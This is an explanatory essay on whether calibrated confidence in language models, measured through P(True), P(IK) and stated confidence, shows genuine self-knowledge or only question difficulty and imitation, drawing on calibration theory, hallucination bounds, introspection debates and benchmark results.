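# Does calibrated confidence show that a language model knows what it knows?

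## What calibration measures and what self-knowledge would add

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather service forecasts an 80% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 80 of them, its 80% forecasts are calibrated. The same check works for a language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, when the model attaches probabilities to its answers. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers could use a reliable probability beside each answer to decide which ones to check.

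It is harder to say whether calibration also reveals something about the model itself. The question in its present form goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. The paper found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice tests. It then argued that if a model's answers stay calibrated even when someone asks whether it knows a particular thing, the model "must know something about what it knows". Self-knowledge in this sense is a model's ability to tell what it in particular knows and does not know.

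The inference from calibration to self-knowledge has a gap, which Kadavath and colleagues noted in a footnote. A model that learns to predict its own successes might only be learning how hard each question is in general. Similarly, a student who has never opened the textbook can guess that the last exercise in a chapter is the one most people get wrong.

### Where the probability comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the most direct measure of its confidence is the probability it puts on its own answer. This works well when the answer is a single token, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. It works badly for free-form answers, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". As Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022)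 explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, token probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to phrase a claim as well as about the claim itself, so a low probability may only mean that there are many ways to phrase it.

Researchers can get around this by having the model judge its answer. They put the answer back into the prompt (the text the model receives), ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True), the probability a model gives that one particular answer is correct. The probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same claim. However, a language model ordinarily cannot distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied, so P(True) has the form of a judgement about an answer, whoever wrote it.

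The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words, as "61%" or "medium confidence". This doesn't require access to the token probabilities, but the wording of the request matters a good deal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100 and then for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.13, so "the model's confidence" may not be a single quantity.

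All of these methods rate an answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to rate a question before any answer exists. They called this rating P(IK), for "I know". They drew 30 answers from the model for each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data, then trained an extra output on the network to predict the label. P(IK) is closer to self-knowledge than P(True), because different models can answer different questions, whereas whether Washington was the first president doesn't depend on the model. It is also more exposed to the objection in the footnote, because it has to be predicted from the question alone.

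### Calibration and discrimination

Write p for the confidence in an answer. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr(the answer is correct, given that confidence = p) = p.

No finite test can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

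ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Researchers choose the bins, and their choice can change the result. Some use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each. Ghosh and colleagues scored the same signal on the same 842 questions and got an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

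ECE does not measure discrimination, which is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one had the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting ties as half. Confidence assigned at random scores about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because only the order matters, dividing every confidence by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

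The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a right one 0.01, while a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution is how widely the accuracy of the different confidence groups spreads around the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right.

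### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Three forecasters each give a probability to every answer.

The constant forecaster gives every answer 70% confidence. All the answers fall in one bin, where accuracy is also 70%, so the ECE is 0. The AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. The squared error is 0.09 for each of the 700 right answers and 0.49 for each of the 300 wrong ones, so the Brier score is 0.21. Building this forecaster requires only the model's average accuracy.

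The two-level forecaster does better. Suppose the model states that forecaster's numbers as its own confidence, giving 90% to 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 40% to the other 400, of which 160 are right. Accuracy matches confidence in both groups, so the ECE is again 0. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 129,600 pairs (540 × 240), the two are tied in 70,800, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 9,600. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (129,600 + 35,400) / 210,000, or about 0.79. The Brier score falls to 0.15. In Murphy's terms, the uncertainty is still 0.21 and the resolution has risen from 0 to 0.06.

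Suppose 600 of the questions were on geography and 400 on history, and the model gets 90% of the geography questions and 40% of the history questions right. A third forecaster, the topic table, uses only the subject of each new question, forecasting 90% for geography and 40% for history.

| Forecaster | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
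| Two-level (the model's own confidence) | 90% on 600 answers, 40% on 400 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Topic table | 90% on geography, 40% on history | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The card gets exactly the same scores as the model, with no contact with the model while it is answering. The card does contain the model's past averages, but anybody with the old test results could have written it. Even another model's averages might work nearly as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that three similar-sized models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions.

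Lin and colleagues left smaller models out of their main experiments partly because those models were so bad at arithmetic that a guess of 0% on every question would have been reasonably calibrated. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to the constant forecaster in Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. On questions of which the models got 28% right, their stated confidence, once rescaled for each model and task, mostly stayed near the average accuracy. It had a better ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), because it had only half the resolution.

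Lin and colleagues used averages like those in the topic table to train the language model GPT-3 to state its confidence. They measured its accuracy on each type of arithmetic question and used that percentage as the target for every question of that type. They acknowledged that "10 × 10 = 100" might therefore get a low-confidence label, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. The trained model may still have learned more than these averages, because it did better on unfamiliar types of question than a simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format.

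Psychologists met the same problem with people long before. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986), 168 undergraduates answered general-knowledge questions, ranked the ones they had failed by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer (their "feeling of knowing"), and then took a further test on them. Their rankings correlated with their later results at 0.28, while a ranking by how many other people had known each answer correlated at 0.38. The students' rankings did contain some information specific to each student, since they predicted the results much better than the average of other people's feelings of knowing (0.12).

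### Privileged access

The topic table uses question-side information, which is whatever can be read from the question alone, such as its topic, format or general difficulty. Model-side information depends on the particular model. For example, Kadavath and colleagues use a question about which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The question's obscurity for every model is question-side information, while whether this model has stored the answer is model-side. Ashuach and colleagues make the same distinction formally by treating a network's internal state on reading a question as a combination of a public component, available to any model that reads the question, and a private one.

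The table cannot distinguish between questions within a subject. It gives all 600 geography questions 90% confidence, so its AUROC among them is 0.5, and it cannot identify the 60 that the model will miss. A model with self-knowledge would be less confident about the particular facts it lacks. Even that would not be conclusive, because a more detailed table, with separate rows for capitals and rivers, could also lower confidence on some of those facts.

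Privileged access is therefore important. It means information about a model's own state that an outside observer of the same question cannot recover equally well. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) add that the process producing this information has to be more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same computation or less. They give the example of a sleeper whose temperature an experimenter takes. If the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, the report is about the sleeper's own body, but anyone in the room could have made it.

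Philosophers have usually expected more of self-knowledge than calibration measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most hold that people know their own minds with special security, or by a method nobody else can use on them. That method need not involve looking inward. On a view associated with Gareth Evans, people can find out whether they believe a war is coming by thinking about the prospects of war. P(True) is somewhat similar. The model is asked whether an answer is true, which is a question about the world, but its response may still depend on what it has stored. So a test for self-knowledge in a language model need not show that the model inspects itself. It is enough to test whether its confidence carries information from inside the model that an outsider would miss.

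### Three explanations for a good score

A model could produce the same numbers as the two-level forecaster because its confidence depends partly on whether the network has the fact. This is the explanation that would justify saying the model knows what it knows.

The model's confidence could just as well come from the difficulty of the question, as the topic table's does. History questions are harder than geography questions, long sums are harder than short ones, and a network trained on enough examples can learn many more such patterns than the table contains.

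Alternatively, the model could be imitating how people express confidence. Writers in its training text state the capital of France outright and hedge about the dates of minor kings. A model that hedges in the same places will be roughly calibrated wherever it knows and doesn't know roughly the same things as those writers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be calibrated by copying a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, which was one reason to test on arithmetic. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer-security quiz but much worse on arithmetic problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so human levels of confidence would not have matched its accuracy.

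Several of these explanations can be true of one model at once, and a calibration curve does not show how much each contributes. To separate the model's own state from the difficulty of the question, researchers can check whether an outside predictor does as well on the same questions, especially those that one model gets right and another gets wrong. They can also hold the question fixed and change what the model has stored. To detect imitation, they can test the model on subjects where its accuracy differs from people's and see whether its confidence tracks its own accuracy or theirs.

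## What theory says about inferring self-knowledge from calibration

Kadavath and colleagues inferred self-knowledge from calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?", and that inference looks stronger when spelled out. Whether a model can answer X is a fact about that model. Suppose a model says how likely it is to know the answer to each of a thousand questions, giving 90% for some and 20% for others, and then answers about 90% of the first group and about 20% of the second correctly. Its confidence matched how often it was right far too closely for luck, so whatever produces that confidence must have information about what the model knows.

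Calibration can be evidence of self-knowledge only if the model's stated confidence varies across questions, because a model that always states its average accuracy is also perfectly calibrated. Even when confidence varies, it might match accuracy for a less interesting reason than self-knowledge, most obviously training.

### Calibration as a by-product of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. Its penalty for each prediction, called log loss or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that has had no further training is called a base model.

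Log loss rewards honest probabilities. Take one event that happens with probability q, and a forecaster who gives it probability p. The penalty is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Its slope is

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the penalty falls while p is below q and rises once p is above it. The only minimum is at p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

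If the true chance of rain is 70%, the average logarithmic penalty (using natural logarithms) is 0.61 for a forecast of 70%, 0.76 for 90% and 0.69 for 50%. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not lowest when the forecast matches the true chance. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), its average would be 0.7 − 0.4p, and the best forecast would be 100%.

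Training a model with log loss does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using points on a line. Half the points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The probability that a point is in class 1 is therefore 0% to the left of −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% to the right of 1. Logistic regression, a standard method that fits a smooth S-shaped curve, cannot reproduce these two steps. The curve with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated, even though logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 50%, which is perfectly calibrated.

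Błasiok and colleagues proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities, such as changing every 70% to 60%, would lower its loss. That change lowers the loss if only 60% of the 70% forecasts come true, and raises it if 70% do. A large network can represent such a relabelling with a few extra layers, so they think it plausible that a well-trained network has already made these corrections. They add that the data matter too. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so they had a low loss on those images but were poorly calibrated on new ones.

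This weakens the inference from calibration to self-knowledge, because the relabelling uses only the original probability. A weather service that sees rain on only 60% of the days it gave a 70% chance can start forecasting 60% for such days without learning any more meteorology. Training can likewise match a model's probabilities to how often its answers are correct without adding any information about which answers are wrong.

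However, pretraining doesn't obviously explain calibrated answers to "do you know X?". Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people's answers to that question depend on what they themselves know. The best possible text predictor would therefore be calibrated about writers' knowledge. If a base model's probability of saying "I know" tracked its own accuracy instead, log loss on human text would not be enough to explain it. But Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) after pretraining, on a record of the model's own right and wrong answers. A classifier trained that way under a proper scoring rule should be roughly calibrated on similar questions, for the same reason that a text predictor is roughly calibrated on similar text.

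### Tokens and claims

The calibration a model gets from pretraining applies to its token predictions, and it can be excellent even in a model that has no beliefs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. These models are naturally calibrated, so when one gives a word a 30% chance, the word follows about 30% of the time. But they mostly produce gibberish, so they make hardly any claims that could be right or wrong.

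The probability a model gives to a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of wording it, and the token-level result does not guarantee that these sums match how often the claims are true. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether they match, running more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing (mostly using another language model), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Models that had gone through post-training (further training after the text-prediction stage, for example with human preferences as the reward) were often overconfident. Reasoning step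 by step before answering made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the argument about relabelling. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that mean "Paris", but is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is this confident. It could lower its log loss by moving probability away from every wording of that answer. This requires adjusting the probabilities for its first token, so the model needs some estimate of its answer before it has written anything. They proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when it has no such correction left to make. They conjecture that pretraining finds these corrections, and have partial proofs and some evidence. They trained a small add-on to base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. The models that learned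 this more easily were also better calibrated.

Of the theoretical results, this one best supports Kadavath and colleagues. If the conjecture holds, a model that is calibrated over meanings has information about itself, because it can predict what it is about to say, but this information doesn't include whether the answer is true. A model could correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia on 80% of attempts and have no sign that Sydney is wrong. It is also unclear how private the information is, since Nakkiran and colleagues did not check whether a different model could learn to predict the same answers from the same questions.

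### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala proved that, for some kinds of fact, a calibrated base model has to produce many hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule or pattern, such as who ate what for lunch at which restaurant last Tuesday. They assume ideal training conditions, in which the documents are independent samples, every document is true, and each contains at most one such fact. They also assume that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z make up, on average, a fraction z of naturally occurring text.

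The result depends on the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which goes back to Alan Turing, that estimates how much a sample has missed as the share of the sample made up of items seen only once. So if half of the documents about lunches report a lunch that no other document mentions, about half of the lunches in further documents will be new. A calibrated model has to reproduce this proportion, so about half of the lunches it writes about must be absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the unseen lunches that took place from those that didn't, and nearly all of the conceivable ones didn't, so nearly all of this half will be false.

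In the exact statement, n is the number of training documents and e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. With probability at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 3e^(−s)/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε)/n).

For 99% certainty, ε is 0.01, so the third term is 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, and the last term is about 6.2/√n. Suppose there are a million documents, a million false statements about lunch for every true one, and a perfectly calibrated model. If half of the facts appear only once, the model must hallucinate in at least 49% of the statements about lunch it generates.

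Kalai and Vempala also constructed a model that almost meets this bound, which shows that the bound can't be raised by much. The model keeps a list of every fact in its training data. It divides a total probability equal to the share of facts seen only once evenly among everything not on the list, and divides the rest evenly among the facts on it. This model is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen only once. It hallucinates despite having a complete record of what it has seen, because its task is to produce text like its training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no conflict with studies, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, in which models could often recognise their own hallucinations when asked.

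The theorem covers only models that generate text without a prompt. It gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, such as most book titles, or facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120,523. Real facts also overlap, and Kalai and Vempala concede that this kind of calibration is intractable to measure in many models.

Two years later Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that respond to prompts and may say "I don't know". They began with the easier task of sorting valid statements from errors. Any base model can be turned to this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability (one divided by the number of possible errors). The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

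error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text they make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is 1 again, the slope of the log loss with respect to s has size δ at s = 1. So unless δ is zero, some small change in s would lower the loss. For birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

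Kalai and colleagues point out that a system without hallucinations is nevertheless easy to build. It could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. By their own inequality, a system that makes no errors of this kind must be badly calibrated, because the text it produces doesn't have the proportions of the text it learned from. At the other extreme, a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of exactly zero and has learned nothing. So on this definition of calibration, a system that never claims to know what it doesn't can be miscalibrated, and a system that knows nothing can be calibrated. (Why hallucinations survive post-training is a separate matter, which Kalai and colleagues put down largely to tests that reward guessing.)

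This definition compares a model with text, whereas Kadavath and colleagues compared stated probabilities with right and wrong answers. The theorems therefore don't refute their inference, but they do invalidate one argument for it, that base models must already have something like awareness of ignorance because they are calibrated. Good text prediction explains that calibration, and it sometimes requires the model to assert things it has no grounds for.

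### Averages and single questions

Even calibration of the relevant kind describes groups of answers, while knowing something, or knowing that one knows it, concerns a single question. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to its answer about a minor composer's birthday, and would give the same answer every time. That answer is either right or wrong, so the 60% can only be checked by pooling it with other answers. The pool might be every answer with 60% confidence, or only those about composers, or only those about birthdays, and the model could be calibrated on one pool and not on another. Calibration on every possible pool would include pools of one question, where the only calibrated confidence is 0% or 100%, so a model that achieved it would know exactly which of its answers were wrong. Any weaker kind of calibration leaves some doubt about the single case, as it did for the topic table,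 which matched the model's scores using only the subject of each question.

Language models partly avoid this problem because, unlike people, they can answer the same question many times from scratch, with some randomness in the choice of words. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. The share that were correct is a frequency for that single question, and it can be compared with P(IK) for the same question. A calibration curve can't replace this comparison because it averages over all the questions in a bin.

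Calibration isn't necessary for self-knowledge either. Someone who gave 60% to every answer they got right and 50% to every answer they got wrong would be badly calibrated, but would know exactly which answers they had right. So a calibration score is weak evidence for or against self-knowledge. Discrimination, or higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, is better evidence when the questions are similar, because their general difficulty then reveals little about which answers are right.

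### Is a causal link enough?

So far the argument has treated self-knowledge as information about what the model knows. The dispute over whether that is enough has mostly concerned introspection, the ability to find out about one's own internal states.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a deliberately undemanding definition, under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The process doesn't have to be immediate or inaccessible to outsiders. They illustrate the definition with two conversations with Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan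 attribute the description to mimicry of human writers.

The other conversation concerned sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words and that the model can't access directly. Gemini was asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting it wrote something about relentless hordes and quivering scents, and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the model reasoned from the sentence to its report.

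Song and colleagues reply that anyone who read the sentence could have done the same, as their example of the sleeper and the thermometer illustrates. They support this with two experiments on four models from OpenAI and Google. In the first, they asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), at temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In the second, they compared a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements that it and the other models made when shown the same sentence as somebody else's text. The models were no better at judging themselves than each other, and none of the methods beat guessing.

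These results count against the elephant conversation more than against the definition. Comșa and Shanahan require reports to be accurate, so reports no better than guessing fail their test too, and they had said that they were not trying to measure how often Gemini was right. They still disagree with Song and colleagues about accurate reports that an outsider could match, and this matters in practice for reports of confidence. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model might judge its uncertainty by privately drawing several answers and seeing how far they agree. They would count the resulting report as introspective, but Song and colleagues would not, since a user could draw and compare the same answers with the same amount of computation.

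Their higher bar seems right for judging calibration, since confidence that a user could match by sampling, or with the topic table, gives no reason to credit the model with knowledge of itself. Song and colleagues also care about the difference because they want introspection to let people bypass outside evaluators, and a self-report that only repeats what an evaluator could find out doesn't do that. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) applies the same idea to grammar, testing whether models have special access to their own grasp of it.

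Some researchers ask for more than privileged access. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Jack Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. The influence must also stay inside the network, which rules out a model that rereads its own output. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. The probability a model assigns to answer B in a multiple-choice test looks like a direct translation, because the network can give B 60% without representing that it is unsure.

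By that standard, even perfect calibration on multiple-choice tests would not amount to introspection. But the claim that a model knows what it knows doesn't require such a strict standard. In *Internal experience machines*, a guide to this literature, the philosopher Robert Long finds no consensus on what AI introspection should mean. He notes that Lindsey and others use "introspection" only for access to internal states, and "self-knowledge" for a model's knowledge of facts about its own behaviour. Whether a model will answer a question correctly is such a fact, so knowing it would count as self-knowledge in this sense.

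### People rely on cues too

Comșa and Shanahan defend their definition partly by comparison with humans. They cite psychologists such as Richard Nisbett, Timothy Wilson and Alison Gopnik for the view that people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's. If that is right, it would be odd to require a more direct kind of self-knowledge from a machine.

Research on memory provides a closer parallel to P(IK). The feeling of knowing, which Nelson and colleagues had students rank, is right more often than chance. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in the 1990s that this feeling comes from trying to retrieve the answer, rather than from first checking whether it is stored. On his account, people judge by how much comes to mind, such as a first letter or a related name, and how easily it comes. They can't tell whether these fragments are correct, so wrong fragments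 strengthen the feeling as well as right ones. The feeling is still fairly accurate, because most of what comes to mind is right. Other psychologists have emphasised the familiarity of the words in the question, which can make people feel they know an answer they have never learned.

If relying on cues disqualified a model from knowing what it knows, it would disqualify people too. This is a good reason to think that a model's confidence can reflect self-knowledge without reading its memory directly. But the argument doesn't apply to every cue. The fragments Koriat described come from a person's own memory, so someone else reading the same question would come up with different ones, whereas the topic of a question is the same for everybody. A model that lowers its confidence because a question is about history is using question-side information, while one that lowers it because few relevant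 details become active in its network is doing something like what Koriat described.

Familiarity is harder to classify. A model's familiarity with a name depends on how often the name appeared in its training text, so it is model-side information. But developers train many models on much the same web pages, so a second model's familiarity with the name could be a fair substitute.

People themselves might not easily pass the test of privileged access. In the experiment by Nelson and colleagues, a table showing how many other people had known each answer predicted students' later results better than the students' own feelings of knowing did. Whether this counts against the students depends on what information a third party may use. Song and colleagues compare a system with third parties who have no "special knowledge of the situation", but they don't say whether a record of how others did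 on the same questions would be special knowledge.

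## Measuring confidence against correctness

To test a model's confidence, researchers usually ask it a set of questions and check its probabilities against an answer key. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with four base models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Those models are weak by the standards of 2026, but most later measurements follow the same design and have some of the same problems.

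### Lettered choices

Kadavath and colleagues took their questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, and from four other tests, including the exam questions of MMLU and the deliberately misleading questions of TruthfulQA. Each question came with a list of lettered answers, and the model had to reply with a letter. The researchers used the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that answer.

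The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA and on a logic test that was hard for them. In almost all cases calibration improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved questions. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG Bench tasks, so the good overall result didn't come only from easy tasks.

Calibration depended heavily on the format. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which makes the model write out its chosen answer in full. The calibration curves also include the probabilities of all the options, so a model gets some credit for giving almost no chance to an obviously wrong answer, such as Michael Jackson as the first US president. For the ECE, Kadavath and colleagues counted only the option the model thought most likely, which gives a larger error.

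Answering a multiple-choice question only requires picking the most plausible option. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the models could judge each option separately by replacing the last one with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. This is a problem for the inference from calibration to self-knowledge, because noticing that none of the answers is right is much closer to noticing that you don't know than picking the most plausible option is.

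However, the models might just have been bad at using that particular option. Kadavath and colleagues showed the 52-billion-parameter model one answer at a time, either the correct one or a random wrong one, and asked whether it was true or false. Its probabilities were again well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### Marking its own answers

P(True) applies the true/false format to the model's own answers. Suppose the model answers "James Monroe" when asked who was the third president of the United States. The researchers put the question and that answer into a new prompt with the options (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). They do this for many questions and compare the probabilities with the answer key, which lists Thomas Jefferson for this one.

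In a second version, the researchers draw five answers to the question and list them all in the prompt before asking the model about one of them. In their example, the answers are Monroe, Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson and George Washington, and the disagreement is a reason to doubt Monroe. This version did significantly better on tasks with short answers but helped less with school mathematics and programming. Since anyone could read the same list, the improvement isn't evidence of privileged access.

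Overall, answers that the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The difference grew with model size, so as models got larger, they improved faster at checking answers than at producing them.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated. Most values were close to 50%, and almost all answers to arithmetic questions got more than 50% whether or not they were right. But the largest model tended to give right answers a higher P(True) than wrong ones. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. The model could apparently already distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, and the examples mostly helped it assign them suitable probabilities.

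The smaller models got almost every mathematics and programming problem wrong, so they could look well calibrated, like the constant forecaster, by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers written by models of the other sizes. Answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it finds believable, or that it may be overconfident about them. The result shows that a model doesn't find answers easier to judge just because it wrote them. It is otherwise limited evidence about self-knowledge, because small models make cruder mistakes, which are easier for any judge to spot.

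Another, simpler signal is how much a model's answers vary across 200 samples per question. On trivia, varied answers suggested that the model didn't know the answer. On programming problems, the signal got worse as models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

### Questions nobody can answer

A model could also show that it knows its limits by declining to answer. Yin, Sun and colleagues built a test of this, called SelfAware, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They collected 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all considered unanswerable, including whether we are alone in the universe and what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. They added 2,337 similar questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. They then tested 20 models, using a text-similarity program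 to detect responses that expressed uncertainty.

Yin and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model hedged on with the share of its hedges that were on unanswerable questions. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions did better. GPT-4 scored 75.47%, against 84.93% for two human volunteers, though they tested GPT-4 and the volunteers on only 100 questions each.

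Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that sorting questions into answerable and unanswerable doesn't measure self-knowledge. SelfAware counts "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable however much the model knows about mountains. The label depends only on the question, so it would be the same for a small model, a large model or a person. They add that in people, the ability to sort such questions is reading comprehension.

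The objection seems right to me in substance, and SelfAware's answerable questions make the problem worse. Yin and colleagues assumed that the models had the knowledge to answer them, but GPT-4 got only 42.64% right. A model with the same accuracy that recognised the limits of its knowledge would hedge on every unanswerable question and on exactly those answerable ones that it would have got wrong. Its F1 on the full set of questions would be about 61%, well below GPT-4's actual score, because the test would count some 1,340 justified hedges as mistakes.

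### After post-training

Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with base models, whereas nearly everyone who uses a language model uses one that has been through post-training. They ran one quick experiment on this, with a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that people prefer. Its probabilities were far too extreme. They fixed most of the problem by raising the temperature to 2.5, which replaces each option's probability pᵢ by

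pᵢ^(1/2.5) / Σ pⱼ^(1/2.5).

With two options, the temperature adjustment lowers 95% confidence to about 76% and 99% to about 86%. The same temperature largely restored calibration on three different tests. The adjustment never changes which option the model prefers and adds no information about the question, so the training had mostly distorted the scale of the model's confidence and left intact its information about which answers were likely to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that a single temperature couldn't correct.

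Later studies found an effect in the same direction. Nakkiran and colleagues often found overconfidence after post-training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning consistently raised the models' confidence in their answers but changed their accuracy little, so calibration got worse. A tuned model's explanations for its answers also became more alike.

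Confidence stated in words can fail more completely. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven small models by having them answer questions and give their confidence as a percentage. For six of the seven, more than 87% of usable responses gave a confidence of at least 95%. Two of them never gave a low number in more than 500 trials. The paper calls this a failure of validity, not of calibration, because a number that hardly ever changes isn't measuring anything. It adds that the finding applies to the numbers stated under this simple prompt, not to what the networks represent internally.

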